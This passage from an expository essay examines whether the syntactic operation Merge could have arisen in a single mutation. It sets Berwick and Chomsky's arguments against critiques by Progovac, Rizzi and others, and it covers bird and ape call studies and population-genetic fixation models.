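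Berwick and Chomsky's second answer is that the Chomsky hierarchy is irrelevant to Merge. The hierarchy classifies rules that rewrite one string of symbols as another, such as "VerbPhrase" as "Verb Determiner Noun", in that order. Merge produces unordered sets, so they say that systems based on it "do not even appear in the hierarchy". They add that Martins and Boeckx have matched the two kinds of Merge to the wrong dependencies. In "where are you going", Internal Merge moves both "are" and "where". The two copies of "are" lie between the two copies of "where", so Internal Merge has created nested dependencies.

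This example defeats the scenario as Martins and Boeckx present it, because nested dependencies cannot mark a stage before Internal Merge if Internal Merge also produces them. Berwick and Chomsky go further and say that it makes no sense to ask which kind of Merge evolved first, because ordinary sentences mix both. That does not follow, because modern sentences mix them only as a result of modern speakers having both, and an ancestor with only External Merge would have spoken differently.

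The hierarchy is also more relevant than Berwick and Chomsky suggest. Linguists can classify a Merge-based grammar by the strings its speakers produce once externalization has ordered the words. *Minimalist Grammar* (2023) describes a well-studied formal version with two separate functions, "merge" and "move", whose languages lie strictly between the context-free and the context-sensitive. Merge-based grammars therefore have a place in the hierarchy, although Martins and Boeckx overstate the memory needed when they assign their second step to the full context-sensitive class. Berwick and Chomsky can reply that such results concern the use of language and not Merge itself. But their own illustration uses a push-down stack, which is the memory of a context-free machine, so they too rely on the hierarchy to explain what the brain had to acquire.

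Their third answer is that Internal Merge is the easier of the two because it requires less searching. External Merge may have to look through the speaker's whole vocabulary and every structure under construction, while Internal Merge looks inside one structure. In {are, {you, {are, {going, where}}}}, Internal Merge has eight candidates, counting both words and smaller sets. External Merge has at least 20,000 if the speaker knows 20,000 words. *Merge on workspaces as Hopf algebra Markov chain* includes a similar idea, that searching within one structure takes less effort than searching across several.

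This answers the claim that Internal Merge is harder in general, but it provides little evidence about which came first. A long search can use a simple mechanism. An animal that combines calls might already be able to choose from a stock of learned items, while looking inside a structure and keeping track of the copy left behind could require something new. Internal Merge also cannot move anything until External Merge has built a structure for it to search. Martins and Boeckx were also concerned with the memory needed to keep several dependencies open at once. Berwick and Chomsky assign this to parsing, which is reasonable if Merge is purely a definition, but a brain that evolved to use Merge needed that memory too.

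Berwick and Chomsky say that they never inferred the number of evolutionary steps from formal simplicity, which they too call a "fallacy". They say their claim concerns one operation, forming a set from two items, which has no halfway point. In their answer to Martins's letter, they also deny having proposed a single mutation. They explain that they tentatively called it "the simplest assumption" in one passage of the book and tempered it in others. They still defend a slight rewiring of the brain as a reasonable supposition.

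The book gave readers good reason to think otherwise. It uses the sentence about small steps and infinite yield to explain why it is hard to conceive of anything other than "some small rewiring of the brain". Berwick and Chomsky are using a fact about the output of Merge to support a claim about the brain, which is close to the inference they reject in 2019. Limiting the claim to Merge does not fix this problem, because even if set formation has no halfway point in mathematics, how many changes the brain needed is still a biological question.

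### An abrupt last step and a single cause

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Both accept that many evolutionary steps came before Merge, although neither lists them. The argument that Merge cannot come in halves can therefore apply only to the last step.

Suppose that the brain's ability to form sets depends on five mutations, and that four of them spread earlier because they improved memory or planning. People with only those four would have no Merge, and the first person with all five would have it completely. Merge would then appear as abruptly as Berwick and Chomsky say, and in one person. But the fifth mutation would not have produced Merge without the other four, and if the five had arisen in a different order, a different one could have come last.

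The last step also need not be a mutation. Huybregts, who strongly defends the all-or-nothing argument, suggests that recursion emerged as a side effect of reorganization in an expanding brain. Many genes could have contributed to that expansion.

An ability can be all or nothing in each person and still spread gradually through a population, with no single mutation responsible for it. Suppose that Merge works fully in people whose memory exceeds some threshold and not at all in anyone else, and that many genes of small effect influence memory, so that it varies along a bell curve. If the threshold is 2.3 standard deviations above the average, about 1% of people have Merge. If selection slowly raises the average by 2.3 standard deviations, half the population has it, and after a further rise of the same size, about 99% does.

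No evidence shows that Merge arose in this way, but the example is consistent with every claim about recursion in the no-half-Merge argument. The argument can therefore support the single-step claim without establishing the single-mutation hypothesis. Defenders of that hypothesis have to rule out such histories on other grounds, for instance by showing that there was too little time for them.

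## Candidates for a stage between no syntax and full Merge

Berwick claims that there is nothing between full Merge and no combinatorial syntax at all. A system that combined words usefully but only up to a fixed size, or that lacked some of what Merge can do, would count against this claim.

### Rizzi's four grades

The linguist Luigi Rizzi (2016) proposed a four-grade scale for such systems in *Monkey morpho-syntax and merge-based systems*, a commentary on research into monkey calls. He starts with a lexicon, which is a finite list of items, and a device that joins two expressions. The grades differ in what the device can join and how much temporary storage it needs.

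| System | What it can join | Temporary storage | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-merge | Nothing | None | "krak" |
| 1-merge | Two words | None | "krak-oo" |
| 2-merge | Also a word and a phrase | One workspace | "he will meet the girl" |
| 3-merge | Also two phrases | Two workspaces | "the boy will meet the girl" |

Campbell's monkeys call "krak" for leopards and "hok" for eagles. In a 0-merge system, calls can't be combined, so every new message needs a new call. But Campbell's monkeys can also add "-oo", which never occurs alone and seems to broaden the meaning, so "hok-oo" is roughly "eagle-ish". If "-oo" counts as an item, this is a 1-merge system, which can combine two items but not three. Its users could say "eat fish" but not who eats it.

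In a 2-merge system, "the" joins "girl", and then "meet", "will" and "he" join the growing phrase one at a time. Sentences can be any length, because every phrase can take another word. But the speaker cannot assemble "the boy" separately and attach it to a finished predicate, as a 3-merge system allows, so subjects are always single words.

The step from finite to infinite therefore comes between 1-merge and 2-merge, where the device first applies to its own output. A 2-merge system can build infinitely many structures, but not all those that full Merge can. It adds words one at a time, so ten words can be added in 10! orders. Swapping the first two makes no difference, which leaves 10!/2 = 1,814,400 groupings. Full Merge allows 34,459,425, about nineteen times as many. Berwick's choice between full Merge and no Merge leaves out both of Rizzi's middle grades, 1-merge and 2-merge.

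These grades are possible, but it doesn't follow that any community ever spoke that way. Samo (2021), in *N-merge systems in adult and child grammars*, searched 102 collections of grammatically annotated sentences from 101 languages, including Swedish Sign Language, for subjects longer than one word. He found them in every language. He also found, in recordings of children learning English and Chinese, that the children preferred the simpler 2-merge pattern early on. This fits Rizzi's ranking, but children may have full Merge and too little memory to use it often. Berwick and Chomsky make a similar point when they reject precursors with short sentences, adding that the same holds for language acquisition "despite appearances" (quoted by Studdert-Kennedy and Terrace).

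Rizzi's best example of a bounded system comes from human speech. In the syllable "cat", the vowel joins the final consonant to form a rhyme, and the first consonant joins the rhyme to form the syllable. The result is hierarchical, with one unit inside another, but the process stops there because neither consonant is itself a syllable. Rizzi suggests that two 1-merge devices work in sequence, the first feeding the second. If he is right, every speaker uses a hierarchical system with a fixed limit, and hierarchy doesn't require recursion.

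### A grammar with two slots

Ljiljana Progovac has tried to reconstruct what our ancestors could have said with something like a 1-merge grammar. *A Gradualist Scenario for Language Evolution* (Progovac, 2016) proposes that the first grammar had one slot for a verb and one for a noun, with no tense and no distinction between subject and object.

She derives this from the layers that syntacticians in Chomsky's tradition find in a sentence. In "Deer will eat fish", the innermost layer is "eat fish", the next adds "deer" as the eater, and the outermost adds "will". The outer layers cannot exist without the innermost one, which can exist alone, so she infers that it came first. The innermost layer alone does not determine whether the fish eats or is eaten.

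Some modern expressions still work this way. "Turntable" and "turncoat" have the same grammar, but a turntable is a table that turns, while a turncoat is a person who turns his coat. In Tongan, a sentence made up of a tense marker, "call" and "Mary" can mean either that Mary calls or that someone calls her. Following the linguist Ray Jackendoff, Progovac calls such constructions "living fossils".

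She argues that this grammar would have been very useful to people who previously had only single words. Her sample vocabulary has fifty verb-like words and thirty-three noun-like ones, enough for 1,650 verb-noun pairs. Some such pairs express ideas that neither word expresses alone, as "killjoy" and "scatterbrain" do. Speakers can also put two pairs side by side, as in "easy come, easy go". This pattern is productive in Hmong, a language of China and Southeast Asia. A search of a 17-million-word Hmong corpus found 3,253 different expressions of this type, used 16,106 times.

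Speakers of a two-slot grammar would still depend heavily on context. They could say "apple eat" and rely on listeners to know that apples don't eat. But they couldn't say that the apple ate the chicken, because without a further layer of grammar, listeners would assume that the chicken ate the apple. Each addition to the grammar would therefore have had its own benefit, as a gradual account requires.

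Progovac thinks that people first used such pairs largely for nicknames and insults, and that quick-witted speakers gained status and mates. She developed this idea into a general theory of human evolution in *Survival of the wittiest (not friendliest)* (Progovac, 2026). In 2016 she conceded that insults might have played only a minor role. The case for a two-word stage doesn't depend on insults, because the pairs would also have been useful for naming animals and coordinating a hunt.

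In her review of *Why Only Us*, Progovac calls Berwick and Chomsky's reasoning against such a stage circular. They argue, she says, that syntax must be very simple because otherwise it could not have evolved, and that it must have evolved in one step because it is so simple. She also points out that they themselves describe the thesis that language is optimally designed as "very far from established". The charge of circularity is partly fair. Linguists also have reasons for Merge that are unrelated to evolution, such as that it accounts for both grouping and displacement, but these don't show that nothing simpler preceded it.

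One weakness of her reconstruction is that the order in which speakers assemble a sentence need not be the order in which its parts evolved. A modern speaker with full Merge can form {kill, joy} by applying it only once, so the compounds show that one application is useful, but not that anyone was ever limited to one. The examples also contain material from later stages of grammar. *Syntax and the brain* notes that verbs in Serbian compounds have an old imperative-like ending and that "Problem solved" contains a participle, and it treats both constructions only as approximations of early grammar.

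Progovac describes a brain-imaging experiment in which phrases such as "Problem solved" produced less activity in Broca's area, a region of the frontal lobe involved in language, than sentences such as "The problem was solved". The full sentences contain more words and more grammar, so one would expect this difference whether or not the shorter phrases are ancient.

Progovac suggests that hierarchical syntax arose several times, perhaps after people had left Africa. Children of any ancestry can learn any language, so if she is right, the capacity for hierarchical syntax probably existed before hierarchical grammars did. The later layers of syntax could then have been mostly cultural inventions.

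### Older abilities as sources of Merge

Koji Fujita of Kyoto University looks for the origin of Merge in action planning. Fujita (2009) argued in *A Prospect for Evolutionary Adequacy* that Merge cannot be divided into simpler operations but had a precursor in the way humans handle objects. In this early version of his proposal, he accepted that Merge is all or nothing and denied only that it was new. If our ancestors already had a recursive procedure for planning actions, they could have applied the complete procedure to language.

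The later *Human language evolution*, which he wrote with Haruka Fujita, does propose stages. They borrow them from Patricia Greenfield, a psychologist who studied how children combine objects such as nesting cups:

1. In pairing, the child puts one cup into another.
2. In the pot strategy, the child puts several cups, one after another, into the same cup.
3. In subassembly, the child puts a small cup into a medium one and then moves both together into a large one.

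The Fujitas call the linguistic counterparts Proto-Merge, which they assign to animal calls; Pot-Merge, which they assign to protolanguage; and Sub-Merge, which they assign to modern language. Subassembly is nearly unique to humans, although some captive chimpanzees have managed it after intensive training.

Their example is "green tea cup". If it means a tea cup that is green, "tea" and then "green" join "cup", as in the pot strategy. If it means a cup for green tea, the speaker first assembles "green tea" and then joins it to "cup". But in both cases Merge joins one word to a pair, and because sets have no order, neither item receives the other. The difference matters for planning an action but not for forming a set. "The boy met a girl" is a clearer case because the speaker must join two phrases, which requires Rizzi's 3-merge. Pot-Merge also applies to its own output, so the step from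 finite to infinite has happened by the second stage.

The Fujitas admit that they cannot say definitively why only humans extended action planning to words or moved from the pot strategy to subassembly. They suggest better working memory and an ability to attend to two targets at once, which might have followed from humans becoming tamer and more curious. The proposal usefully starts from an ability that other animals share. Chimpanzees put a nut on a stone anvil and hit it with a hammer. A researcher can write this as {hammer, {nut, anvil}}, but showing that the chimpanzee's brain represents the task in that form is much harder.

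Shigeru Miyagawa, a linguist at MIT, and his colleagues worked out rules for the proposal that language joined an expressive system like birdsong (E) to a lexical system like primate calls (L). Berwick was a co-author of their early papers. A whole birdsong conveys one message, while the units of the lexical system refer to things. The Fujitas quote the rules, in which EP and LP are phrases of the two types:

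EP → E LP
LP → L EP

The first rule turns EP into E LP, the second turns that into E L EP, and the first can then apply again to give E L E LP. Neither rule is recursive alone, because neither produces the type of phrase it expands, but together they can apply without limit. Two finite systems could therefore have produced an infinite one as soon as they combined, without a long series of intermediate grammars.

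The proposal's main difficulty is explaining what joined the systems. Miyagawa and his colleagues first attributed the connection to movement and agreement, and he and Nóbrega later attributed it to Merge. The Fujitas object that a brain with these operations would already have recursion, so joining the systems would explain nothing further. They also doubt that birdsong corresponds to grammatical words such as tense markers, and point out that an alarm call both identifies a predator and expresses fear. The proposal may help explain where the materials of language came from, but it does not provide a working grammar between 1-merge and Merge.

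### Call combinations in birds and apes

Living animals provide examples of simple combination. Biologists call a combination compositional if its meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. In the trivial kind, the meanings add up, so a "French surgeon" is both French and a surgeon. In the nontrivial kind, one part modifies the other, so a "skillful surgeon" is skillful at surgery but not necessarily at anything else.

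The best experiments concern the Japanese tit, a small songbird. In *Experimental evidence for compositional syntax in bird calls*, Toshitaka Suzuki, David Wheatcroft and Michael Griesser (2016) played recorded calls to wild birds. Listeners scanned for danger when they heard "ABC" calls and approached when they heard "D" calls. They did both when they heard ABC-D, but rarely when the researchers reversed the order. In 2017 the same team replaced the D call with the willow tit's equivalent call. The birds responded to this artificial combination too, which suggests that they were using a rule and had not merely memorized ABC-D.

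Suzuki and Yui Matsumoto (2022) then tested whether the birds treat the two calls as one unit. Tits mobbed a model predator more readily when ABC-D came from one loudspeaker than when the two parts came from separate ones. Suzuki and Matsumoto called this ability "core-Merge". The name overstates the ability, because the birds' response depends on order, while the sets that Merge forms are unordered, and the experiment did not require the birds to combine the two-call unit with a third call.

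In the 2025 study *Extensive compositionality in the bonobo communication system*, Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend analyzed 700 recordings of wild bonobos, one of our closest relatives, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They described the context of each recording with about 300 features, such as what the caller was doing, and compared the contexts of call combinations with those of single calls. They found four compositional combinations, three of them nontrivial.

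Cédric Girard-Buttoz and colleagues, in *Versatile use of chimpanzee call combinations promotes meaning expansion*, studied 4,323 utterances from 53 wild chimpanzees in Ivory Coast. They compared 16 two-call combinations with their component calls. Some combinations added the two meanings together, some narrowed them, and some were non-compositional, with a new meaning that the parts did not predict, like an idiom. In both ape studies, researchers inferred meaning from the circumstances in which the animals called, so the results are weaker evidence than the playback experiments about what listeners understand.

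Rizzi noticed that all the monkey combinations he reviewed involved two calls, and he asked whether this was an accident of the sample. For chimpanzees, the apparent two-call limit was partly an accident of the sample. In an earlier study of 4,826 recordings from 46 chimpanzees, Girard-Buttoz and colleagues (2022) found 390 different sequences, including three-call sequences that contained familiar pairs. But a chain in which each call only influences the next could produce the same pattern. To show that a pair had become a unit, researchers would need evidence that the meaning depends on grouping, as in "old men and women". To show recursion, they would need evidence that the unit can enter a larger one in the same way, with no fixed stopping point. Nobody can observe an infinite set of calls, but English speakers can put "John thinks that" in front of any statement and change its meaning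 each time, and no animal is known to do anything equivalent.

Apes trained by humans have not acquired full Merge. Progovac cites two-sign combinations such as "hide peanut" from the bonobo Kanzi and "cookie rock", for a stale bun, from the gorilla Koko. These resemble her two-slot grammar and, like it, do not extend beyond two elements.

However, the lack of any sign of Merge in animal calls is less conclusive for Berwick and Chomsky than for their critics. If Merge first served thought, as Berwick and Chomsky propose, an animal could have it without showing it in its calls. In her review, Progovac asks how anyone could show that other animals lack a Merge used only for thought.

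### Removing the limit

Defenders of the all-or-nothing premise can accept all these examples and reply that a device that joins only words is a different operation from Merge, and that an animal with such a device still has to make the jump to an unlimited one. Rizzi's scale supports this reply, since his 1-merge system never applies to its own output. But defenders who reply this way give up Berwick's claim that there is no combinatorial syntax short of Merge, and they allow for the precursors that *Why Only Us* excludes.

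On Rizzi's list, the only new requirement for 2-merge is a workspace that can hold a finished phrase while the speaker adds another word. Our ancestors already had some form of short-term memory, so the remaining change in the brain could have been modest and still had very large effects on what they could say.

People limited to joining two words might have approached recursion without any biological change. They could learn "turncoat" as a single word and then join it to "kill", producing a three-part expression. A community could build up many such expressions by memorizing one pair at a time. The remaining step would be to use a new pair in a larger expression immediately, without first learning it as a word. No direct evidence supports this history, but it shows how a stage before recursion could have been useful despite a limit on combination.

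If the change was small, why did no other species make it? One possible answer is that other animals have little use for it. Twelve kinds of call can form 144 ordered pairs, many more than the 16 combinations in the 2025 chimpanzee study, so chimpanzees could use many more pairs before they needed longer messages. The Fujitas similarly argue that Merge has nothing to combine in an animal without words.

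A larger vocabulary does not seem to be enough, though. In the 1970s Herbert Terrace and his colleagues taught the chimpanzee Nim more than a hundred signs and found that his longer strings mostly repeated signs from his shorter ones and added little information. Something besides a shortage of words kept Nim's messages simple, perhaps a missing connection, too little memory, a lack of interest in saying more, or several of these together. As Boeckx wrote in Inference, there is "no direct link between genes and Merge", and behavior alone cannot show how many genetic changes separated Nim from a child.

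## How a single mutation would arise and spread

Researchers can use population genetics, the mathematical study of how gene variants become common or die out, to judge the single-mutation hypothesis without knowing which gene changed. The hypothesis requires that a mutation gave one person Merge and then spread until everyone carried it. The probability that both steps happened is the product of their two probabilities, so the hypothesis is unlikely if either step is very improbable.

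### The first bearer's luck

Berwick and Chomsky (2016), in *Why Only Us*, complain that other writers on the evolution of language underestimate chance. Their main example comes from a study of 16,959 Icelandic women. Those who carried a particular rearrangement of chromosome 17 had about 10% more children on average than the others, yet by Berwick and Chomsky's count 764 of the carriers had no children. A new mutation starts with one person, who may also have no children even if the mutation is advantageous on average.

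In a stable population, each copy of a gene leaves one copy in the next generation on average. Suppose that a helpful mutation leaves 1.1 copies on average, and that the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, a standard description of random counts. The probability that it leaves no copies is then e^(−1.1), or about 33%, compared with e^(−1), or about 37%, for a mutation with no advantage. A 10% advantage, which Berwick and Chomsky call huge, therefore makes little difference in the first generation. Population size makes no difference, because only the number of children the first carrier has matters. Berwick and Chomsky describe a new variant as sitting in a "stochastic gravity well", which it has to escape by luck before selection can spread it further.

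In their book, Berwick and Chomsky write that a mutation with a 10% advantage is 99% certain to reach fixation once about 461 people carry it. This number is probably a mistake, because it fits an advantage of 1%. By the fixation formula given below, 48 copies are enough for a 10% advantage. The lower number helps their argument, since a few related families could include 48 carriers.

Berwick and Chomsky also defend the idea that evolution can take large steps. In 1930 R. A. Fisher, one of the founders of population genetics, compared adaptation to focusing a microscope. A tiny turn of the wheel has an even chance of sharpening the image, while a large turn will almost certainly blur it. Fisher concluded that organisms adapt through very small changes. Motoo Kimura later pointed out that Fisher had ignored the risk that a new beneficial mutation dies out by chance. Small improvements are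 lost this way more often than large ones, so mutations of intermediate size should contribute most. H. Allen Orr then considered series of mutations and found that a few large ones tend to come early, with many smaller ones after them. Berwick and Chomsky compare this pattern to the shrinking bounces of a ball, and in their reply to Boeckx in Inference they stress that the first step may be the largest.

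This is a good answer to anyone who thinks evolution must always be slow. But Orr's results describe a series of steps, so they support a large first step better than a change made in only one step. Berwick and Chomsky say they are defending a middle ground. They reject "miracle macromutations" and the "hopeful monsters" of Richard Goldschmidt, who proposed in 1940 that a new species might appear in one generation.

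Berwick and Chomsky's examples of abrupt change include the origin of the eye. According to the biologist Walter Gehring, the eye began when a cell captured a light-sensitive pigment, which was an all-or-nothing event. Such cases show that abrupt steps have happened in the history of life, but not how likely one was in a particular population of a few thousand people. Berwick and Chomsky's discussion of chance deals mainly with how a useful mutation survives once it exists.

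### The chance of reaching fixation

De Boer and colleagues accepted Berwick and Chomsky's premises for the sake of argument and estimated both probabilities. They put the effective population size, N, at no more than 10,000 to 15,000, with a low point of a few hundred about 140,000 years ago. N is the size of an idealized, randomly mating population that would evolve as the real one did. It can be much smaller than the actual number of people, because people mostly find partners within their own group. In their simulation, de Boer and colleagues used 1,500, the approximate size of a typical group of modern hunter-gatherers who share a language.

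The other main quantity is the selection coefficient, s. If people without the mutation have a fitness of 1, its bearers have a fitness of 1 + s. Most evolutionary models assume that s is small, but a mutation responsible for a cognitive revolution should have had a large effect. Even so, s could not be arbitrarily large, because prehistoric parents could raise only a limited number of children, however intelligent they were. De Boer and colleagues considered values up to s = 1, at which bearers leave twice as many offspring as everyone else.

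They then used a method that Kimura developed, which treats the mutation's share of all gene copies as a quantity that wanders at random while selection pushes it upward. Without further mutation, the share ends at either 0 or 1. If it starts at p₀, the probability that it ends at 1 is

p_fix = (1 − e^(−4N·p₀·s/(2 + s))) / (1 − e^(−4N·s/(2 + s))).

Each person has two copies of a gene, so the population has 2N copies and a new mutation starts at p₀ = 1/(2N). The exponent in the numerator then becomes −2s/(2 + s), and N drops out of it. With N = 1,500, the denominator is practically 1 for all three advantages below:

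- For s = 1, the probability is 1 − e^(−0.667), or about 0.49.
- For s = 0.1, it is 1 − e^(−0.095), or about 0.09.
- For s = 0.01, it is 1 − e^(−0.00995), or about 0.01.

A mutation that doubled its carriers' reproduction would have an almost even chance of spreading to everyone. One with a 10% advantage would spread about one time in eleven, and one with no advantage only once in 3,000.

The formula gives a mutation a slightly lower chance of survival than Berwick and Chomsky's calculation does, because it assumes more variation in the number of offspring. With their Poisson distribution, a mutation escapes extinction about 18% of the time when s = 0.1 and about 80% when s = 1.

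Time is not much of an obstacle for one favorable mutation either. A neutral mutation that reaches fixation takes about 4N generations on average to do so. For N = 1,500, this is 6,000 generations, or 150,000 to 180,000 years at 25 to 30 years per generation. The time falls rapidly as the mutation's advantage grows. De Boer and colleagues therefore conclude that a mutation for Merge could have spread fast enough if it gave a large advantage and was dominant.

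### Why one copy has to be enough

A dominant mutation has its full effect in a person who inherits one copy of it, while a recessive mutation needs two. The first person with a new mutation has only one copy, because the same change is very unlikely to occur twice in one embryo. If the mutation for Merge had been recessive, its first bearer would not have had Merge, and neither would that person's children by a partner without the mutation. The first person with Merge would have been a later descendant whose parents both carried the mutation.

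Selection has little effect on a recessive mutation while it is rare, because almost no one has two copies. Even if chance had raised the mutation to 1% of all copies of the gene, only about one person in 10,000 would have had two copies in a randomly mating population. De Boer and colleagues found that recessive mutations very rarely reach fixation, even when two copies give a large advantage.

Many mutations fall between the two, so that one copy has some effect and two have more. Such mutations suit a gradual account, in which each makes a small difference. They don't fit the claim that Merge is either wholly present or absent, because a person with one copy could not have half of Merge. The single-mutation hypothesis therefore requires full dominance.

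Berwick and Chomsky suggest that a mutation in an enhancer could take effect in its first bearer. An enhancer is a stretch of DNA that doesn't code for a protein but helps switch a gene on in a particular tissue. A change in an enhancer is less likely than a change in the gene itself to cause damage elsewhere in the body, and they say it can take effect when only one of a person's two copies is altered. An immediate effect is therefore plausible, but one altered copy may not have the same effect as two. An altered enhancer usually affects only the gene on its own chromosome, so a second altered copy would often strengthen the effect. For Merge to appear in the first bearer, one copy would have to be enough to take the developing brain past whatever threshold Merge requires.

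Dominance also slows the final stage of the spread. When 90% of gene copies are of the new type, 99% of people have at least one and therefore have Merge. Most of the remaining old copies belong to people who have Merge, so selection cannot easily remove them. When the new type reaches 99%, one person in 10,000 still lacks Merge. In a small population, chance can eliminate the last old copies, but the mutation may take much longer to reach fixation than Merge takes to become nearly universal.

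### The first speaker with no one to talk to

These calculations also assume that the advantage doesn't depend on how many other people have Merge. If Merge had been useful only in conversation, its first bearer would have gained nothing from it, and its benefit would have grown as it became more common. Biologists call this positive frequency-dependent selection.

De Boer and colleagues modeled the simplest case, in which the advantage rises in proportion to the mutation's frequency, and found that fixation became much less likely. If the advantage would be 1 when everyone had the mutation, it is only 1/3,000 when there is one copy among 3,000, so the mutation has to become fairly common by luck before selection helps it much. A rough calculation with the same method gives a fixation probability of about 1.5%, compared with 49% when the advantage is always 1. The probability now also depends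 on population size. It falls to about 0.5% with N = 15,000, because the mutation has to spread to more people by luck before it brings the same benefit.

A new way of speaking could even have been harmful at first. The Panda's Thumb's *Bards, Poets, and Cliques* (2011), a post on a blog about evolution, considers two types of speaker, the Bards and the Poets. If the two types have any trouble communicating with each other, selection works against the Poets while they are rare. Their gene variant can take over only after its frequency passes

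1 − √((1 + c)/(1 + 2c)).

This formula can be derived by assuming that the Poets' variant is dominant, that two Poets in conversation each gain 1 unit more than two Bards would, and that a Bard and a Poet each lose c units. If c = 1, the threshold is 1 − √(2/3), or about 18% of gene copies. No value of c raises it above about 29%, but a new mutation in a population of 1,500 starts at 0.03%. According to the post, some researchers have concluded from this result that language is a cultural innovation.

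Merge might not have caused such trouble. Someone with Merge could presumably still have used the same calls or words as other people. In that case c would be zero, and Merge would have been useless in conversation, but not harmful, until someone else had it.

The first speaker would soon have had others to talk to. A parent with one copy of a dominant mutation passes it on to half of their children on average, and small children talk mostly with their family. In a family with four children, two would typically have Merge, along with the parent. Both models assume that people interact at random, so they underestimate how often bearers of a rare variant would have met one another. An advantage in communication is therefore more feasible than the models suggest, although it would have begun only with the first speaker's children.

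Berwick and Chomsky avoid the problem by attributing the advantage to private thought, a claim that needs its own evidence. Yet they write that frequency-dependent effects "might be exactly what would be expected" in the evolution of language. They don't pursue this because models based on game theory work best for very large populations at equilibrium, with no mutation and no sexual recombination. That is a good reason to distrust those models, but not to dismiss the effect. If much of Merge's benefit depended on other speakers, the 49% estimate is too high, even for a mutation that eventually doubled reproduction.

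Gradual accounts face the same difficulty. De Boer and colleagues acknowledge that mutations favored because they improved communication would have spread less easily at first. They answer that when many mutations have small and similar effects, losing one matters less, because another like it will probably occur later. A unique mutation for Merge, if lost, might never have occurred again.

### How rare large improvements are

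To estimate how often a mutation with a given advantage occurs, de Boer and colleagues turned to a 2003 paper by Orr, whose earlier work Berwick and Chomsky had used to defend large steps. Orr reasoned that a species has already been through a great deal of selection, so few of the possible changes to its genome would improve it. Those few lie at the extreme upper end of the range. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, then implies that the size of beneficial effects follows an exponential distribution. This holds for many common starting distributions, including the bell curve. The probability density is

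p(s) = α·e^(−αs).

A fraction e^(−αs) of beneficial mutations have an advantage of at least s, so the average advantage is 1/α. α has to be estimated from measurements that include mutations that would later have died out. Such data exist only for organisms that evolve very rapidly. De Boer and colleagues used a small data set on an RNA virus, published in 2004 by Rafael Sanjuán, Andrés Moya and Santiago Elena. Fitting the curve in two different ways gave α = 37 and α = 53. Since a lower α makes mutations with large advantages more common, they chose 30 to avoid biasing the result against the single-mutation hypothesis.

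With α = 30, the average beneficial mutation raises reproduction by about 3.3%. About 5% of them raise it by 10% or more, and about 1 in 11 trillion at least double it.

Large mutations are more likely to survive, so they make up a larger share of the mutations that reach fixation. De Boer and colleagues combined the two probabilities in an approximation. For α = 30 and a population of 1,500 or more, it comes very close to

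share of fixed beneficial mutations with an advantage of at least s = e^(−30s) × (16 − 15e^(−2s)).

The average advantage of a fixed beneficial mutation is then about 0.065, roughly twice the average for all beneficial mutations.

In the simulation, de Boer and colleagues drew fixed mutations at random from this distribution and added up their advantages until the total passed 1. By the approximation, this takes about sixteen mutations on average. Almost every run included at least one mutation with an advantage between 0.1 and 0.4, but a single mutation was exceedingly unlikely to provide the whole gain. They therefore favor a moderate number of fairly important mutations. *Analysis of Mutation and Fixation for Language*, a shorter version of the work by de Boer, Thompson and colleagues, puts the typical advantage at around 0.1. Mutations with smaller advantages tend to die out, and those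 with much larger advantages hardly ever occur.

This result is closer to Berwick and Chomsky's middle ground than to Fisher's tiny steps. The disagreement is over whether one such mutation could have been enough.

### How large an advantage Merge needed

The answer depends heavily on the advantage that one assumes. The fixation formula and the approximation give these values:

| Advantage (s) | Probability that one such mutation reaches fixation | Share of fixed beneficial mutations at least this large |
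|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 33% | about 3 in a million |
| 1 | 49% | about 1 in a trillion |

De Boer and colleagues say that the supposed mutation must have brought an enormous advantage, and they call a total gain of 1 modest. But the advantages Berwick and Chomsky discuss in their book are ten times smaller. They call 10% huge, and they take 0.10 as an upper limit when they consider how many beneficial mutations could have reached fixation in humans. They base this limit on adults' ability to digest milk sugar, one of the strongest recent cases of natural selection in our species. If Merge gave an advantage of 0.1, the model gives little reason to reject a single mutation, since nearly one in five fixed beneficial mutations would have had an effect at least that large.

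A 10% advantage could be enough even for something as important as Merge, because the advantage to its first bearers need not match its eventual importance. People who planned a little better might have raised slightly more children, while art and science developed much later, as knowledge accumulated. In the shorter version, de Boer and colleagues say they use fitness as an approximation of functionality, but the two can differ greatly. Digesting milk is a minor change in what a body can do, yet it spread quickly because it helped people survive and have children. Merge might have been a major change in the mind with a similar or smaller effect on reproduction.

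However, the model classifies mutations only by their effect on reproduction, so the 19% is not the probability that a mutation would produce Merge. A mutation with an advantage of 0.1 might instead protect its bearer against a disease. Nobody knows what fraction of such mutations, if any, could turn a brain without Merge into one with it. Neither side has estimated this fraction, although it is the most important number for assessing the single-mutation hypothesis.

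Using virus data adds further uncertainty. With α = 37 instead of 30, the share of fixed mutations with an advantage of at least 0.1 falls from 19% to 11%, and with α = 53 it falls to 3%. Human mutations might also have larger effects than those of the virus. Orr assumes that a species is already well adapted, which may be less accurate when it has just entered a new environment or begun a new way of life. Berwick and Chomsky cite microbe experiments in which early mutations often had the largest effects. If the true distribution has a thicker upper tail than an exponential curve, large improvements would be even more common.

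For an advantage of 1, though, the virus data would have to be extremely misleading to change the result. For even 5% of fixed mutations to be that large, α would have to be about 4. The average beneficial mutation would then raise reproduction by 25%, which is hard to believe for humans. The model is therefore strong evidence against a single mutation that doubled reproduction, but weak evidence against one that raised it by 10%.

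### Gains that add up

The simulation also assumes that small gains add up. Sixteen mutations can raise fitness by a total of 1 only if each brings a benefit of its own. If Merge cannot be partly present, the earlier mutations would have had to help in some other way, such as by improving memory, or spread by chance.

De Boer and colleagues write that they grant all of Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions. They do so for the single mutation, but the gradual history they compare it with is incompatible with an indivisible Merge, as they acknowledge in their discussion. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that an improbable route is still the best explanation if no other route is possible, and that an improbable origin fits the fact that language arose only once. Berwick and Chomsky quote the biologist Ernst Mayr, who estimated that there may have been as many as 50 billion species, only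 one of which developed the intelligence needed for civilization.

This reply is reasonable, but the argument from time was meant to show that there was time for only one mutation, whatever one thought of Merge. If the case against several mutations now depends on Merge being indivisible, population genetics adds little independent support to the linguistic argument.

De Boer and colleagues do not fully answer the argument from time, however. They calculate how long a mutation takes to spread and point out that several can spread at once, but their model includes no estimate of how often beneficial mutations occur. In the shorter version, they concede that estimating the duration of the different scenarios "is still a challenge".

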